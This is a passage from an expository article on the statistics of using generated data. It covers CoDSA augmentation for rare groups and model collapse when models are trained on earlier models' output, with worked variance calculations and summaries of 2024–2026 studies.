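The amount of generated data also affects a hypothesis test's false-positive rate. Shen and colleagues suggest limiting the amount so that this rate stays close to its intended value, and they estimate the rate with a second generator fine-tuned on a different half of the data. That check can miss errors that both generators took from the same pretraining. In *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (2025), adding generated control patients to simulated trials increased power in one setting, most clearly with threefold augmentation, and little or not at all in another. False-positive rates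 rose with the amount of augmentation.

### Rare groups

In the hospital example, the borrowed generator adds about as much information as 43 real patients, however many patients the hospital has. With the best weight, adding its data triples the effective size of a group of 20 but makes almost no difference to a group of 2,000. A moderately biased generator is therefore most useful where real data are scarcest, provided that its bias is no larger there, which is hard to check with only 20 patients.

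*Conditional Data Synthesis Augmentation* (Tian and Shen, 2025) proposes CoDSA, a method that generates data for chosen groups. The analyst trains a generator on one part of the real data and pools its output with the rest, using a validation set to choose the split, the number of generated rows and each group's share of them. Splitting the data keeps the generator's errors separate from those in the remaining real data, but leaves fewer real observations for the final analysis.

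The error bound depends on whichever of four quantities is largest: the limits of the predictor itself, its sampling error, the mismatch between the groups' shares in the pool and in the target population, and the generation error. More generated data reduce the sampling error and can correct the shares, but they give the generation error more weight. The theory assumes that the members of each group in the training data resemble those in the target population. If a hospital's few elderly patients are unusually healthy, generating more patients like them will not correct this.

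In one simulation, a fifth of the 4,000 training observations belonged to a rare class, but the test weighted both classes equally. The table shows the prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| Training data | Common class | Rare class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.18 | 1.04 | 0.61 |
| With SMOTE | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| With CoDSA, no outside data | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
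| With CoDSA, pretrained on outside data | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

CoDSA clearly did better than SMOTE, an older method that creates new members of the rare class by interpolating between similar real ones. Part of CoDSA's gain over the real data alone came from balancing the classes, which an analyst could also do by giving the rare observations more weight. Tian and Shen did not report a comparison with that reweighting.

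A second simulation, with a numerical outcome, shows how much the outside data can matter. Without them, CoDSA lowered the typical error in the sparse region from 0.80 to 0.58 but raised it elsewhere from 0.38 to 0.68, and the overall error rose slightly, from 0.624 with real data alone to 0.632. Pretraining on 10,000 further observations with the same structure lowered the overall error to 0.524. Tian and Shen argue that a well-tuned CoDSA should never do worse than real data alone, because tuning can set the amount of generated data to zero. Without the outside data, however, CoDSA did slightly worse even after tuning on 400 validation observations.

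In their theory, the gain comes from a pretrained network that compresses the data into fewer variables. In the simulated classification task, ten measured features depended on only three hidden variables. If the relevant functions have two degrees of smoothness, ten times as much data lowers the theoretical error by a factor of 1.4 in ten dimensions and 1.9 in three. The advantage disappears if the compression loses important information.

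An experiment with handwritten digits used a more realistic source of outside information. Tian and Shen wanted to recognise unusual digits by training on images of the digit 3, but the smaller of their two collections supplied only 508 of these. They taught the generator that collection's style using its digits other than 3 and 5, then generated 3s in that style. The score for telling 3s from 5s in that collection rose from 0.936 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect. The test used only 150 images of each digit from each collection.

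### Training on the output of earlier models

Generated text and images now appear on the internet, where developers collect training data for new models. If each model is trained on the previous one's output, errors can build up.

Suppose a researcher fits a normal distribution to the ages of 100 real patients, generates 100 ages from it, fits a new distribution to those alone, and keeps repeating the last two steps. Each round of generation adds noise with variance σ²/n to the estimated average, so after t fits, including the first on real data, the estimate has variance tσ²/n. If the researcher also re-estimates the spread each time, the distribution tends to narrow. After 100 further rounds, the standard deviation typically falls from 10 years to about 6, and very young and very old patients become rare.

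Keeping all the earlier data changes the result. In round t, the new batch makes up only 1/t of the pool, so its noise e_t moves the pooled average by e_t/t. The variance is therefore

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or 1.645, times the original. For t = 2, it gives the 25 percent increase from pooling equal numbers of real and generated ages.

The next table gives the standard error, in years, of the average age. In the middle column, the researcher discards all earlier data but generates t times as many ages in round t.

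| Round | Latest 100 only | Latest batch, growing each round | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.28 | 1.28 |

If each generation's batch is as large as the accumulated pool but earlier data is discarded, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically. Keeping the old data therefore helps for reasons beyond sample size. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives how quickly the batches must grow to keep the error bounded when earlier data is discarded. For estimating an average, it is enough for batch size to grow as any power of the generation number t greater than 1. Harder estimation problems need faster growth.

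### The experiments on model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first. Nearly all the models trained this way tended to repeat phrases. In one example, a text about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation (Scimex, *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*). When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

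Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old data usually remain available when new data appear. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round they generated a new collection of the same size and either replaced the old data with it or added it to the old data. The error on held-out stories rose for every model when they replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they kept it. A larger set of purely generated stories slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, as in the middle column of the table.

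The other experiments gave less uniform results. For a diffusion model of molecular shapes, replacement raised the error sharply in the first round on generated data and little after that, while accumulation kept it roughly constant over eight rounds. For a network that generated faces, the error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. The language experiments also started from machine-written text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories.

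Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the π²/6 limit for linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended it to a large family of standard models, including logistic regression, for large samples. They also simulated a procedure that keeps all the data but saves compute by training each model on only n randomly chosen observations. Its variance seemed to level off at a higher value, though they could not tell whether it was still growing slowly. For the average, a calculation like the one above gives a limit of about 2.9 times the original variance.

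These limits assume that the model can represent the truth. Suppose instead that each generator's output averages half a year more than its training data. With replacement, the bias grows by half a year in every round. With accumulation, it grows by 0.5/t in round t. The total bias is then about 1 year after 10 rounds and 2 years after 100, and it keeps growing. This may be why the face generator's error kept rising.

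### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, and they list other meanings, such as a loss of variety or the amplification of earlier models' faults. By their definition, accumulation prevents collapse in the normal example, even though the variance ends up 64 percent higher than if the researcher had stopped after the first 100 real ages.

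*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses a stricter standard, that the error should keep falling as the training set grows. It shows for regression that even a small fixed share of poor generated data eventually stops this improvement. In the age example, if 1 percent of the pool is generated data that are 1.5 years too high, the estimate has a bias of 0.015 years however large the pool becomes. A hospital would need more than 400,000 real patients before this bias was as large as the sampling error. The same share could be a serious problem for developers who rely on larger datasets to keep improving their models.

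Later mathematical work mostly confirms the difference between replacing and accumulating data. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for linear regression that replacing the data each round makes the error grow without limit with probability one, not only on average. When data accumulates, the expected error stays bounded even if the inputs change from round to round.

Other researchers ask how to weight the data when new real observations keep arriving. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies models that learn from one another, cites a paper whose title contains the answer for one case, *Golden ratio weighting prevents model collapse*. The average shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose each round combines n new real ages, with weight q, and n ages generated from the previous estimate, with weight 1 − q. In the long run, the variance of the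 estimate is

(σ²/n)(1 − 2q + 2q²)/(2q − q²).

This is smallest when q² + q = 1, which gives q = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The variance is then also 0.618 times that of the new real ages alone. The generated ages help here because they carry information from earlier real samples. A researcher who had kept those samples could do better still by averaging them all.

Verification can also add information in each round. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this over many generations of linear regression. The checker must have information that the generator lacks, so checking only whether the output resembles the original training data adds no information.

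These results are still hard to apply to large language models. Abdel-Azim and colleagues write that the use of generated data is fairly well established in the later stages of training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions, but that its effects on pretraining are poorly understood, according to their review. Developers often do not know which of the pages they collect are generated, so they cannot give those pages a separate weight.
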